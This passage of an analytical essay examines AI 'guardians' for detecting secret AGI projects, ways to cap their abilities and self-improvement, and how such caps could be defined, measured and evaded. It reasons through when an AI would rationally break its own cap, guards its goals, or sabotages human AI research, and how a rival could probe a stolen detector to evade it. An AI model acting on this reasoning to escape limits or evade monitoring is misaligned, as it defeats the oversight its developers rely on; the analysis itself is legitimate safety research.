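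Some narrow AI could win power but would be useless for police work. A program that played nuclear strategy as well as AlphaZero plays Go would not help anyone find a hidden laboratory. A system that could read everybody's secrets would help, so Turchin thinks an information advantage offers the best opportunity. His historical example is the machine Alan Turing built to break the German Enigma cipher. It could do only one thing, and it also gave the Allies evidence that they were ahead, because the Axis would have adopted harder codes if it had had a similar machine.

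### Could it dominate without improving itself?

Turchin lists conditions from several writers under which an AI could gain a decisive advantage without improving itself. Alex Mennen's main condition is that the AI must be better at taking over the world than at programming AIs. Sotala's is that at least one of the AI's offensive abilities must exceed humanity's ability to defend itself. The AI must also have an advantage over other AIs and states, not just unaided people.

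A narrow system could meet these conditions for a while. But Turchin expects any decisive advantage to be temporary, perhaps lasting no more than a year, so the state would have to turn it into worldwide control very quickly. He also admits that most of his methods would give only what Sotala calls a major advantage, which is considerably weaker than a decisive one. A smaller advantage would probably make the takeover more dangerous and violent.

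He acknowledges other dangers. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. If it won, it might become a totalitarian government, corrupt officials might use the system for themselves, and people who resisted might turn to catastrophic terrorism. The state would more likely act for nationalist reasons than to prevent superintelligence. Without advanced AI, the new government might fail to foresee later dangers, but if it developed some, it would face the control problem again.

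Most of these dangers come from the state, so limiting the AI's intelligence wouldn't remove them. But an AI police force doesn't require conquest. Governments could run one together under a treaty, and the main technical question would be whether a detector could be good enough while remaining narrow.

### Services instead of an agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can build AI with superhuman skills without building superhuman agents, meaning systems that act on the world to achieve their goals. He treats advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task. A translation service might know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, because that knowledge can improve a translation, but use it only to translate. Its developers would build and upgrade it with separate tools, so it would not need the ability to improve itself.

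A detection system built this way might have separate services to examine satellite images, read power meters, and compare company accounts with chip purchases. Another service could combine their findings into a list of sites worth visiting. People would decide which sites to visit, and inspectors or police would go.

Drexler expects senior officials to keep control of strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, but he accepts that speed is often critical in tactical ones. If a guardian had an hour to stop an escaping AI, the decision would be tactical, and its owners would be tempted to let a service cut the power without human approval. That service would then be a small, simple agent.

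Separating skill from agency also leaves the skill available to whoever controls the service. Drexler thinks his approach makes it easier to handle what AI systems might choose to do, but he draws attention to what people might choose to do with them. The risks he lists include bad actors and the use of AI services to build dangerous agents. A rival project could use good services as easily as the guardian could.

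*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), an earlier report, describes a method for making the services narrow. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of a system.

1. A powerful AI rewrites an AI system to make it as small as possible while preserving its ability to learn. The small system loses facts that it could learn again, such as the vocabulary of Chinese.
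2. Developers teach copies of it only what they need for particular jobs, and control everything that goes in.
3. They can shrink each specialist again to remove its ability to learn. They can also restart it from a saved copy after every task, so that it doesn't accumulate information.

Limiting a system to superhuman ability in one area seems promising for proving theorems or designing aircraft, two of Drexler's examples, because such a system may not need to know any human language or politics. A detector of secret projects would need to know a lot about both. Drexler concedes that when a system has informal knowledge of the world, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what else it can infer. He also warns that specialized systems that are safe individually might be risky when combined.

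Another drawback for a guardian is that the method assumes the developers already have an AI that can build systems more intelligent than itself. The guardian's builders would therefore have to create the kind of AI they wanted to stop everyone else from creating.

### The Scientist AI

Another design keeps general intelligence and removes the goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that most loss-of-control risks require an AI to have intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and could only answer questions. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. The AI would start fresh with every question, so it could not carry a secret plan from one to the next.

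The Scientist AI's creators could use it as a guardrail on another AI. Before the other AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the guardrail would block the action.

A guardian could submit its own plans to such a check, which might prevent some disastrous raids. But a secret project would not submit its plans, so to help with detection, the Scientist AI would have to estimate from a file of evidence whether a particular site was hiding a rival. People or other machines would have to collect the evidence and act on the estimate.

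Careful estimates would be valuable because secret projects are rare. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 sites hide one, and that an inspector obtains a power reading that a secret project is a thousand times more likely to produce than a harmless site. The probability that this site hides a project is only about 17 per cent, which is enough to justify a visit but far too low to justify a missile strike.

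Forecasts can also change what they describe. If a government learned of a forecast that it would start a secret project, it might expect an attack and start the project to protect itself. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for the probability in an imagined world where the answer has no effect. A second copy of the system could then judge whether revealing the answer would do harm.

A user could fairly easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent by writing software that repeatedly asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and reports the result back to it. Bengio and colleagues warn about this and propose guardrails, laws and security measures to prevent misuse. A guardian's owners would have an unusually strong reason to do this, because a detector may be too slow if people have to read its reports before anything is done.

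The design also doesn't reduce how intelligent a detector must be. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because otherwise the AI might easily get around it. Much the same should apply to a detector when a rival's AI is hiding something from it. If the Scientist AI worked as intended, people could make it very intelligent with less fear that it would pursue its own goals, but they would still have to keep it ahead of rivals' AIs.

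The question-answering system that Bengio and colleagues propose is still a research plan, and researchers have tried its underlying methods only on fairly small theories in particular fields. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models as guardrails, which they admit are not perfectly reliable. They also think humanity may eventually need a safe superintelligent *agent* to defend it against a rogue system, so by their own account a system that only answers questions might not be enough.

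### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky doubts that builders can choose an AI's skills so precisely. In *AGI Ruin*, he says that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for red cars will also work for blue cars. Likewise, he thinks the best methods for solving the problems people want an AI to solve, which are also the easiest for training to find, will readily solve problems they don't want it to solve.

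The strength of this objection depends on how much two tasks have in common. A car's colour makes no difference to driving it, but Go and chess are different enough that a network trained only on Go can't play chess. AlphaZero used the same general learning method for both games but trained a separate, narrow player for each. A scope cap therefore seems feasible for a system that has stopped learning and whose work has little in common with anything dangerous.

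Some detection tasks need only narrow skills. A program can learn to recognise the rhythm of AI training in an electrical signal without learning anything about how to seize control. The objection that detection requires broader abilities is much stronger for a system that must recognise new AI research or see through a clever disguise, because these tasks overlap with the abilities the cap is supposed to exclude.

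Suppose a detector can tell which new AI research ideas would produce a more capable AI. It flags 99 per cent of the ideas that would work and 1 per cent of those that wouldn't. A laboratory has 10,000 ideas, of which ten would work. If it tests only the flagged ideas, it will run about 110 experiments instead of 10,000 and still find nearly all the ideas that work. The detector doesn't have to invent anything, because a less capable AI or graduate students could supply the ideas.

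The builders could reply that an AI police force needs to know only whether somebody is *trying* to build a more capable AI. A detector that recognised the attempt but couldn't predict whether it would succeed would be much less useful to a laboratory than one that could. It would also send the police after many hopeless projects, but governments might accept that in return for a safer detector. They could make detection easier still by banning all large training runs.

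Deception raises a similar problem. A detector has to recognise front companies, forged logbooks and mundane cover stories, and much of what it needs for that would also help it hide things itself. The skills are not identical, since a bank clerk can recognise a forged note without being able to print one. But somebody who has a copy of the detector can use it to practise evading detection. If it misses one plan in a hundred, a rival that tests 300 unrelated plans on a stolen copy has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that it misses.

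Bengio and colleagues hope that a Scientist AI could understand deceptive agents and predict their behaviour without becoming one. If they are right, its knowledge of deception would matter much less because it would have no goals. But this would no longer be a scope cap in the original sense, because the guardian would know nearly everything a dangerous AI knows. Its safety would depend on its having no goals and on who was allowed to question it.

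### How uneven are real systems?

Some AI systems are far better than people in one field and useless in others. *AGI Ruin* says that AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky uses this to show that human ability does not limit what AI can do, but it also shows that a machine can be extraordinarily good at one thing without being dangerous. He also mentions AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that critics once doubted even a superintelligence could solve.

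Detection lacks some of the features that made Go easy to master. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, so a program can generate as many practice games as its computers allow. Nobody has a rulebook for secret AI projects or a large collection of past examples of them, and people hiding one will change their methods when they learn what the detector looks for. Turchin himself thinks nobody is likely to build a perfect model of the world without AGI.

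The builders might make their own examples by training one AI to hide simulated projects and another to find them. If this worked, they would have a superhuman detector and an AI that was superhuman at concealment. They could delete the second AI, but they would have to be sure that nobody had copied it first.

General-purpose models provide evidence on the other side. Bengio and colleagues say that the leading ones are rapidly developing skills in deception, persuasion, long-term planning and cybersecurity, which a scope cap would have to keep apart. For example, a guardian might need cybersecurity skills to find projects on private computers, but its builders would not want it to be good at deceiving them.

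Bengio and colleagues note that AI can be superhuman in some areas, such as the number of languages it has mastered, and still lack other abilities. They therefore expect dangerous skills to improve steadily, perhaps without any single moment when AI becomes generally intelligent. This unevenness is mildly encouraging for a scope cap because it means abilities need not all rise together. But it helps a guardian's builders only if they can choose which abilities lag behind.

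The growing cyber skills of general-purpose models make the narrow route look less natural than it did when Turchin wrote that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged. A narrow system might still match them, but the leading companies now concentrate on general-purpose agents. A state could train a specialist on the output of one of these agents, but it would then have to find out which other abilities the specialist had picked up.

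A detector generally needs broader abilities when the rival controls more of the evidence. For example, a data centre's owner can falsify its logbook more easily than he can hide its heat.

| Detection task | Breadth of ability needed | Would a scope cap be practical? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare chip serial numbers with a register | Very narrow; ordinary software is enough | Yes |
| Find large data centres in satellite images | Narrow: image recognition | Yes |
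| Recognise AI training from a power meter | Narrow: statistics and some knowledge of how chips behave | Yes |
| Trace chips through front companies | Moderate: languages, trade, law and common methods of fraud | Probably, if people do the investigating |
| Check whether code matches its declared purpose | Broad within computing: programming and AI training methods | Partly; the same knowledge helps people write such code |
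| Judge whether a new idea would make AI more capable | Deep knowledge of AI research | Hardly; the detector could help a laboratory choose its experiments |
| See through a disguise designed by people | Broad: AI research, human motives and deception | Hardly |
| See through a disguise designed by a rival's AI | Broad, and probably at least as capable as the rival's AI | No; safety would have to come from something else |

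## Can self-improvement be defined well enough to forbid it?

A guardian that has to see through a rival AI's disguises needs broad abilities, so a scope cap can't make it very safe. Its builders could instead test a broadly capable system and then forbid it to improve itself. To write that rule, they would have to decide what counts as self-improvement.

Yudkowsky calls a system of this kind a "known-algorithm non-self-improving agent". The page of that name on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes a powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that doesn't modify itself extensively. Its advantage might come from running on a very large cluster of computers. People would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve. Several safety problems would then become much simpler, including how to limit dangerous abilities.

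Builders can't rule out self-improvement just by deciding not to build a self-improving system. Humans can't edit their own brains, but they invented calculators because they didn't like how they did arithmetic. An AI that can't change its own code might likewise build devices that think for it in ways it prefers. The more its way of thinking differs from the one it would choose, the more closely people would have to supervise it, and they might still miss some cases. A rule that protected only a guardian's code wouldn't stop it from building such devices, though whether it would want to is a separate question.

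### Does it matter which AI does the designing?

In the comments below the page, Christiano objected that he saw no meaningful distinction between an AI modifying itself and an AI designing other AI systems. Engineers already use powerful computational tools to develop AI. The tools will improve, and at some point human help will add nothing. He argued that if people can control one year's AI systems, letting them help design the next year's systems doesn't make those new systems much harder to control. And if an AI designs new systems against its builders' wishes, the builders have already lost control of it.

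Yudkowsky drew the line where humans stop understanding the algorithms. He replied that a neural network in training can be described as improving itself, but that training doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer know what is going on. He worried about AI systems that create algorithms too unfamiliar for existing methods of inspection and control, and he expected such systems not to help at all with controlling what they created. His precedent was Eurisko, a program that achieved some self-improvement but didn't help its author, Douglas Lenat, with any of the problems of control.

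Christiano thought "not at all" was too strong. An experiment can show whether a new AI design performs better, but judging whether it does what people want may require a person. That could make humans comparatively better at control work without making AI useless for it. He granted that keeping the same designs for longer makes control easier in some respects, but doubted that the difference is fundamental.

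That concession is enough to give a growth cap some value. The cap is meant to keep the guardian close to the system that people tested, and a new design defeats that purpose no matter who produced it. Christiano is right that the "self" in self-improvement matters little, since a guardian that builds a better guardian is as worrying as one that edits its own code. His point about lost control applies best to a guardian that openly disobeys. If the guardian has only a small flaw, a cap could limit the damage while people look for the flaw.

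Yudkowsky's line is also less clear for current systems than he hoped. He wanted people to know the algorithm and be able to monitor the AI's thoughts. Developers understand the algorithm that trains a large neural network, but they can't read most of what the network has learned. Another commenter on the Arbital page imagined an agent that gradually swaps the features it uses to describe its data for better ones. Its makers would always know the algorithm, but they might understand less and less of its thinking.

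### Editing its own code or weights

The simplest rule forbids a guardian to change its own code or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) sort the many things AI researchers call self-improvement by what changes: the weights, the training data, the objective, the architecture (the network's basic layout) or the code as a whole. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that practises on problems it has invented also changes its data, and one that grades its own answers changes its objective too. A fully recursive self-improver would change all five, but Weston and Foerster consider such a system theoretical for now.

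A ban on any change to the weights would therefore forbid ordinary training. Banning only full recursion would forbid nothing that developers do today, even though they already routinely train leading models on data that models write themselves and use AI systems to grade answers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, even includes systems that can "learn from experience and improve performance" in its definition of AI.

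A rule against changing the guardian's code or weights is easy to check. The builders can compute a short digital fingerprint of both on the first day and check every morning that it still matches, since changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. But this check would miss a guardian that became more capable by building itself a tool, such as a calculator, because its code and weights would stay the same.

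### Creating something as capable

A broader rule also covers anything the guardian makes. One of the best-known versions is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. It states that no AI should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and assist. The ban includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

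This wording covers both exact copies and a separate, better guardian. It is much less clear whether it covers specialists. A guardian might build twenty models, each far less capable than itself overall but better at one job. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler expects AI to improve in roughly this way, with many separate services helping to develop new ones, without any single agent that rewrites itself.

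The words "be able to" cause another problem because, read literally, they forbid a system from having the ability to improve or copy itself, even if it never does. A guardian that could recognise dangerous AI research could probably do some of it, so it might violate the red line from the start.

Another approach is to ban the research regardless of who does it. *Article VIII* of the same draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, restricts new methods for creating frontier models if they "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Inspectors then don't have to find out whether a person or an AI had the idea. However, the rule would also bind the guardian's engineers, and it wouldn't stop the guardian from running old methods on ten times as many chips.

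### How much human help is enough?

The Beijing statement permits self-improvement if humans approve it and assist with it. Approval can mean as little as pressing a button, and the statement doesn't define assistance.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, would forbid any AI to have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", as quoted by starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticises the plan. The ban exempts "trivial functions" and an AI coding assistant correcting typos, but it covers a language model that trains itself by optimising its parameters. The blogger would also count writing a program that searches for good training settings as trivial, though such a program directly improves AI. Programmers often let an assistant draft a function that they could have written more slowly themselves, and it is hard to say how much time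 the assistant must save before its role becomes major.

One of the plan's authors replied that the ban applies only to "found systems", which developers find by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. A reader pointed out that this includes nearly all useful AI systems today, such as ChatGPT. Exempting hand-written systems therefore does little for the industry, but the distinction could be useful for a guardian. Its builders might let it write an ordinary program that people can read while forbidding it to train a new model.

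Requiring people to take part doesn't necessarily slow progress either. Weston and Foerster want humans and AI to do AI research together, which they call "co-improvement". They argue that this would be both safer and faster than letting AI improve itself alone, and they expect it to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. A rule that allowed any improvement involving a human would permit the whole process.

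### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Human involvement can also decline without anyone deciding to end it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow AI's growing role in building its successors.

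The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

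According to figures in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the share of Anthropic's work that a ban on self-improvement would have covered in August 2026 depends almost entirely on where the ban began.

| The ban starts at | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development covered |
|---|---|
| AL3, AI collaborates | More than 90% |
| AL4, AI leads | 26% |
| AL5, AI works alone | None |

In February the AL4 share had been below 1 per cent. Over the next six months, a ban on AI-led work would gradually have gone from covering almost nothing to covering a quarter of the company's research. A company could easily avoid a ban on AL5 by keeping one employee to approve each result, which would keep the work at AL4.

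People also see very little of the work they nominally oversee. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any moment in August. Mint reports that automated monitors check every action and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those go to a person.

The remaining human work limits the speed of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company sees this as an example of Amdahl's law. Under that law, if people must still do a fraction *h* of the original work at their original speed, the whole process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before, even if the AI does everything else instantly. The limit is 10x if people do a tenth of the work and 100x if they do a hundredth.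 For a guardian, requiring people to spend a minimum number of hours examining each change would therefore restrain growth more than requiring a signature.

The index depends heavily on AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists just over sixty tasks, which its researchers rated by judgement and called a first attempt. The index is probably good enough to show a large change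 over six months, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a guardian has broken a rule.

### Can testers measure the result?

A rule could avoid these distinctions by limiting the result. For example, it could forbid the guardian's score on a fixed set of tests from rising noticeably above its first score. Testers would then respond to an improvement in the same way whether the guardian had edited its weights, built a calculator or followed an engineer's suggestion.

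The rule still has to specify which result it forbids. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates a policy framework that uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean any case of AI accelerating AI development. According to the framework, there are already early signs of this. Raj reports that Anthropic reserves the term for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously, which hasn't happened.

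*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* offers a more precise measure. AI accelerates research labour by a factor *Y* if it is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work *Y* times faster, assuming the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries. A fivefold acceleration of labour doesn't necessarily make research progress five times faster, because research needs more than labour. A limit on labour acceleration could therefore be much stricter or looser than it looks.

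How much AI speeds up AI research is hard to measure even inside a single cooperative company. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A survey on the use of the company's models provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and respondents to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

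METR then investigated from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. If a law had forbidden any acceleration above 1.5x, Anthropic would have been over the limit by METR's best estimate, but it could have pointed to the lower end of the range. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

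Outsiders can't easily check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A guardian's testers would face a worse version of this conflict, since detailed proof of how the guardian had improved could teach a rival to do the same.

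Tests can also be too easy. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours. To test a guardian already above human level, testers would need tasks too hard for any person, and they would still have to recognise a correct answer.

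Designers could avoid part of this problem by comparing the guardian with a copy saved on its first day, which doesn't require anyone to judge how intelligent either version is. The two versions could compete 1,000 times at hiding and finding simulated projects. If they are equally good, the current version should win about 500 times, give or take 16. If it wins 550 times, it has almost certainly improved.

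A test for self-improvement should always compare the guardian with its first version. A guardian that wins 51 per cent of its contests against last year's version would look unchanged in 1,000 trials. If it improves by that much each year, and the gains add up as they do in chess ratings, after ten years it would win about 60 per cent of its contests against the first version. But the test would miss improvements in skills that the contests don't use, and it works only if both versions try to win. It also detects an improvement only after the guardian has made it, which could be too late if the improvement is large.

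### Seven test cases

The definitions are easier to compare if each becomes a specific rule.

- *Act:* the guardian must not change its own code or weights.
- *Product:* it must not create an AI system of similar or greater overall ability.
- *Human involvement:* it must not change itself, its tools or its computers until a person approves.
- *Measured result:* its score must not rise noticeably above its first score. Testers examine one copy, without extra tools, on the original computers.

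The second column of the table shows what a sensible growth cap would do. "Forbid" means the guardian may not take the step on its own authority.

| What the guardian does | Sensible cap | Act | Product | Human involvement | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from past cases which companies tend to lie | Permit | Wrongly forbids if the weights change | Permits | Wrongly forbids until approval | Wrongly forbids if the score rises |
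| Keeps notes on suspects | Permit | Permits | Permits | Wrongly forbids if notes count as a tool | Permits |
| Writes a better program for searching shipping records | Permit once people have read it | Wrongly permits it unread | Wrongly permits it unread | Correct | Wrongly permits it unread |
| Rents ten times as many computers | Forbid | Wrongly permits | Wrongly permits | Forbids | Wrongly permits |
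| Runs a thousand more copies of itself | Forbid | Wrongly permits | Forbids | Forbids | Wrongly permits |
| Trains a specialist that is better at hacking | Forbid | Wrongly permits | Wrongly permits | Forbids | Wrongly permits |
| Advises engineers to adopt a design they can't fully evaluate | Forbid | Wrongly permits | Wrongly permits if people build it | Wrongly permits if they approve it | Wrongly permits until they install it |

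The human-involvement rule does best on dangerous cases, but only if the people who approve changes understand them. It does badly on routine cases because a guardian with a million copies might write millions of notes a day, and people who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them.

The builders could restrict extra computers and copies without defining self-improvement, by limiting how much computation the guardian uses. Inspectors can measure the guardian's computation in much the same way as they would measure a rival's. The builders could also rule out the specialist by forbidding the guardian to train any model, however weak.

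Advice is harder to control because it is part of the guardian's job. When the guardian reports that a laboratory's new method is dangerous, it also tells its own engineers that the method probably works. The ban in *Article VIII* would forbid the engineers to use the method, but they would have a strong reason to ask for an exception if they thought a rival was catching up.

A strict growth cap could combine all these restrictions: fixed code and weights, a fixed amount of computation, no training of other models, and no new program until a person has read it. Inspectors could check most of this without defining intelligence. The guardian could still learn from its notes, and would need to, because its rivals would keep changing how they hide. But current language models can follow written instructions, so enough notes on how to investigate, plan and persuade could make the guardian considerably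 more capable without any change to its weights. The builders could limit the length of the notes and require plain language, but the guardian would then forget some of what it had learned about its rivals.

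## Would a capped guardian have reason to lift its own cap?

However carefully builders define a growth cap, the guardian may look for ways around it, because greater ability helps with nearly any task.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument in 2008. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) explains it with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine will protect itself because it expects fewer paperclips if it is destroyed. It will also protect its present goals and gather resources, since both lead to more paperclips. In 2012 Bostrom refined this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes improving one's own intelligence. An agent with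 this incentive seeks ability only because it is useful for its goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn the argument into a simple model. An agent divides its resources among several regions of the universe and acts in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce more, and technology counts as a resource. Extra resources never remove an option, so the agent will collect them unless its goals give it a specific reason not to.

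Goertzel's guardian has an inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence, which gives it a reason to leave its cap in place, but that reason may be too weak. In the model, an agent that places some value on the region where humans live may still interfere there if it gains enough elsewhere.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, expects an advanced AI to search by default for ways to defeat a simple block on self-improvement. He therefore wants designers to remove the incentive to self-improve. Otherwise, their only protection is a safety measure that the AI has reason to defeat.

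### What the mission adds

A capped guardian would have reason to lift its cap, because its mission requires it to be stronger than its rivals. If it never improves, it may fail completely, whereas a paperclip machine that never improves can still make plenty of paperclips. The guardian's reason to lift its cap grows as its rivals become more capable.

Goertzel thinks Omohundro's argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to an AI competing for survival with others of roughly equal intelligence and power. His guardian would have no equal on Earth, and one of its goals would be to keep it that way. He allows for two exceptions, alien minds and a rival that sneaks past the guardian's defences.

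The reply doesn't answer the argument as Benson-Tilsen and Soares present it, since their agent has no competitors and gathers resources anyway. The exception for a hidden rival is also very large, because catching such rivals is the guardian's job. If one appears, the goal of staying ahead conflicts with the inhibition against becoming smarter, and Goertzel's list doesn't rank them.

A capped guardian can have reason to lift its cap before any rival exists. It may have missed a rival, and improving itself takes time, so if it waits until it finds one as strong as itself, it may have waited too long.

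### The goal-survival threshold

Improving itself is also risky for the guardian, because its goals might change in the process. A guardian that became much more capable but lost interest in its mission would have failed by its present standards.

Suppose the guardian succeeds with probability *c* if it keeps its cap and *i* if it improves, provided that its goals survive. They survive with probability *s*, and if they don't, the mission fails. Improvement then succeeds with probability *s* × *i*, so it pays whenever

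*s* > *c*/*i*.

If the capped guardian succeeds with probability 0.90 and the improved one with 0.99, the threshold is about 0.91. The guardian should leave itself alone unless it is quite confident that its goals will survive. If rivals then cut the capped figure to 0.50, the threshold falls to about 0.51, and a gamble only slightly better than a coin toss becomes worth taking. (If the same rivals also cut the improved figure to 0.80, the threshold is 0.63.)

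This calculation leaves out the guardian's inhibition against breaking its cap. If the guardian dislikes breaking the cap as much as losing *k* from its probability of success, the threshold becomes (*c* + *k*)/*i*. The table keeps *i* at 0.99.

| Chance of success under the cap | No inhibition | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 | Never pays |
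| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A weak inhibition against lifting its cap is enough to restrain the guardian while it is winning. Its builders would probably test it in those conditions, so they would learn little about what it would do when it began to lose. To work in every case, the inhibition must be about as strong as the guardian's desire to succeed. But a guardian with such a strong inhibition would let a rival win rather than lift its cap, and its builders may not want that either.

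The assumption that changed goals mean certain failure may be too pessimistic. An AI that had lost its original goals and wanted to rule the world would still have a good reason to suppress rivals. Suppose that a guardian with changed goals would stop them all with probability 0.5. With no inhibition, if the capped guardian's chance of stopping them is 0.90, the threshold probability that its goals survive falls from 0.91 to 0.82. If the capped guardian's chance is 0.50, any nonzero probability that its goals survive is enough to justify lifting the cap.

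A guardian that cares only about stopping rivals has less to lose if lifting its cap changes its goals than one that also cares about human welfare, so it has less reason to be careful. Its builders have an easier task, though, because they only have to write down a single prohibition.

### Would it fear its own successor?

Law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because a more capable AI threatens its less capable creator for the same reasons it threatens humans. In the terms above, he thinks *s* is low.

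He imagines a paperclip AI that wants to build a better one. It could copy its goal into the successor, but if the goal is that *it* makes as many paperclips as it can, the successor will want to make the paperclips itself. The two then compete for metal, which the successor is better at getting.

The AI could avoid this if it and its successor shared one objective. But training often teaches a system to value something that only coincided with the reward. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys, in a game where chests always outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. A paperclip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learned to value casting it. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would still regard it as a disaster. The original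 also couldn't copy its real values into the successor, because it can't read its own network any better than people can.

Salib argues that whether a particular AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and aligning its successors. He expects them in that order because most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will pause at about the human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

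A guardian would surely see that lifting its cap could endanger its goals, since it has to understand AI research to police it. But it would weigh that danger against what it would lose by keeping the cap. Salib's paperclip AI loses little by staying as it is, so a modest risk to its goals is enough to deter it. A guardian that expects to lose to a rival has much less to protect, so the same risk is less likely to deter it.

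Some of Salib's other obstacles also shrink for a guardian. Its goal could be that no rival exists, whoever stops them, and a successor with that goal would be an ally. (Salib expects AIs to have self-regarding goals by default, because training has to reward a system for what it does itself. A guardian with such a goal might want to *catch* rivals, and would be rather disappointed if there were none.)

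An AI could also make itself faster by improving its hardware, without retraining. Salib calls this a "relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement", though he thinks it could still produce new goals. He is reassured because it would take many conspicuous steps, and perhaps a chip factory, so people might notice and intervene. But Goertzel's guardian already controls robots and robot factories, and any guardian that confiscates chips will have a supply of them. People would find it hard to tell preparations for an upgrade from the guardian's normal work.

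Salib grants that an AI which had solved alignment could improve itself without risking its goals. Goertzel's guardian will have to closely watch the research meant to produce its friendly successor. If people learn how to keep an AI's goals stable as it becomes more capable, the guardian may learn this too, and would then lose its main reason not to improve itself.

He also concedes that an arms race could make AIs improve even if each would prefer not to. He hopes they could cooperate better than humans do, perhaps by showing one another their code. It would help that there might be only a few at first. But the people running a secret project won't show its code to the guardian they are hiding it from. A rival's human owners may also keep improving their AI regardless of what the AI wants.

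Salib suggests that AIs afraid of being overtaken might sabotage human research into better AIs. They would in effect be unappointed guardians, and if the sabotage stopped working, they too would have to choose whether to improve themselves.

### Random desires and chosen ones

Philosophers have questioned whether seeking more intelligence would serve as wide a range of goals as Bostrom supposed. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, with no possible world favoured in advance, and asks what a rational Sia would probably do.

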